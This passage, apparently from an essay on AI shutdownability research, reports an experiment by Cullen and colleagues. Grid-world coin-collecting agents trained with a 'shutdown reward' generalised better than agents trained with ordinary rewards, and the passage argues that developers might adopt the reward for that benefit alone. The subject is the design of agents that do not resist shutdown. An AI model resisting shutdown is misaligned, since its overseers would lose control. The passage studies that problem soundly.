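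Engineers might also adopt a derived method for reasons unrelated to its theory. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks to collect coins on grids. On unfamiliar grids, the networks trained with the shutdown reward collected a larger share of the available coins than those trained with ordinary rewards, by 11% with one training algorithm and 17% with another. This surprised the team, who suspect that choosing at random helps prevent overfitting, much as other kinds of randomness in training do. If developers adopted the reward for this benefit, a survey of their motives would show no interest in incomplete preferences, even though the reward was derived from a theory about them.
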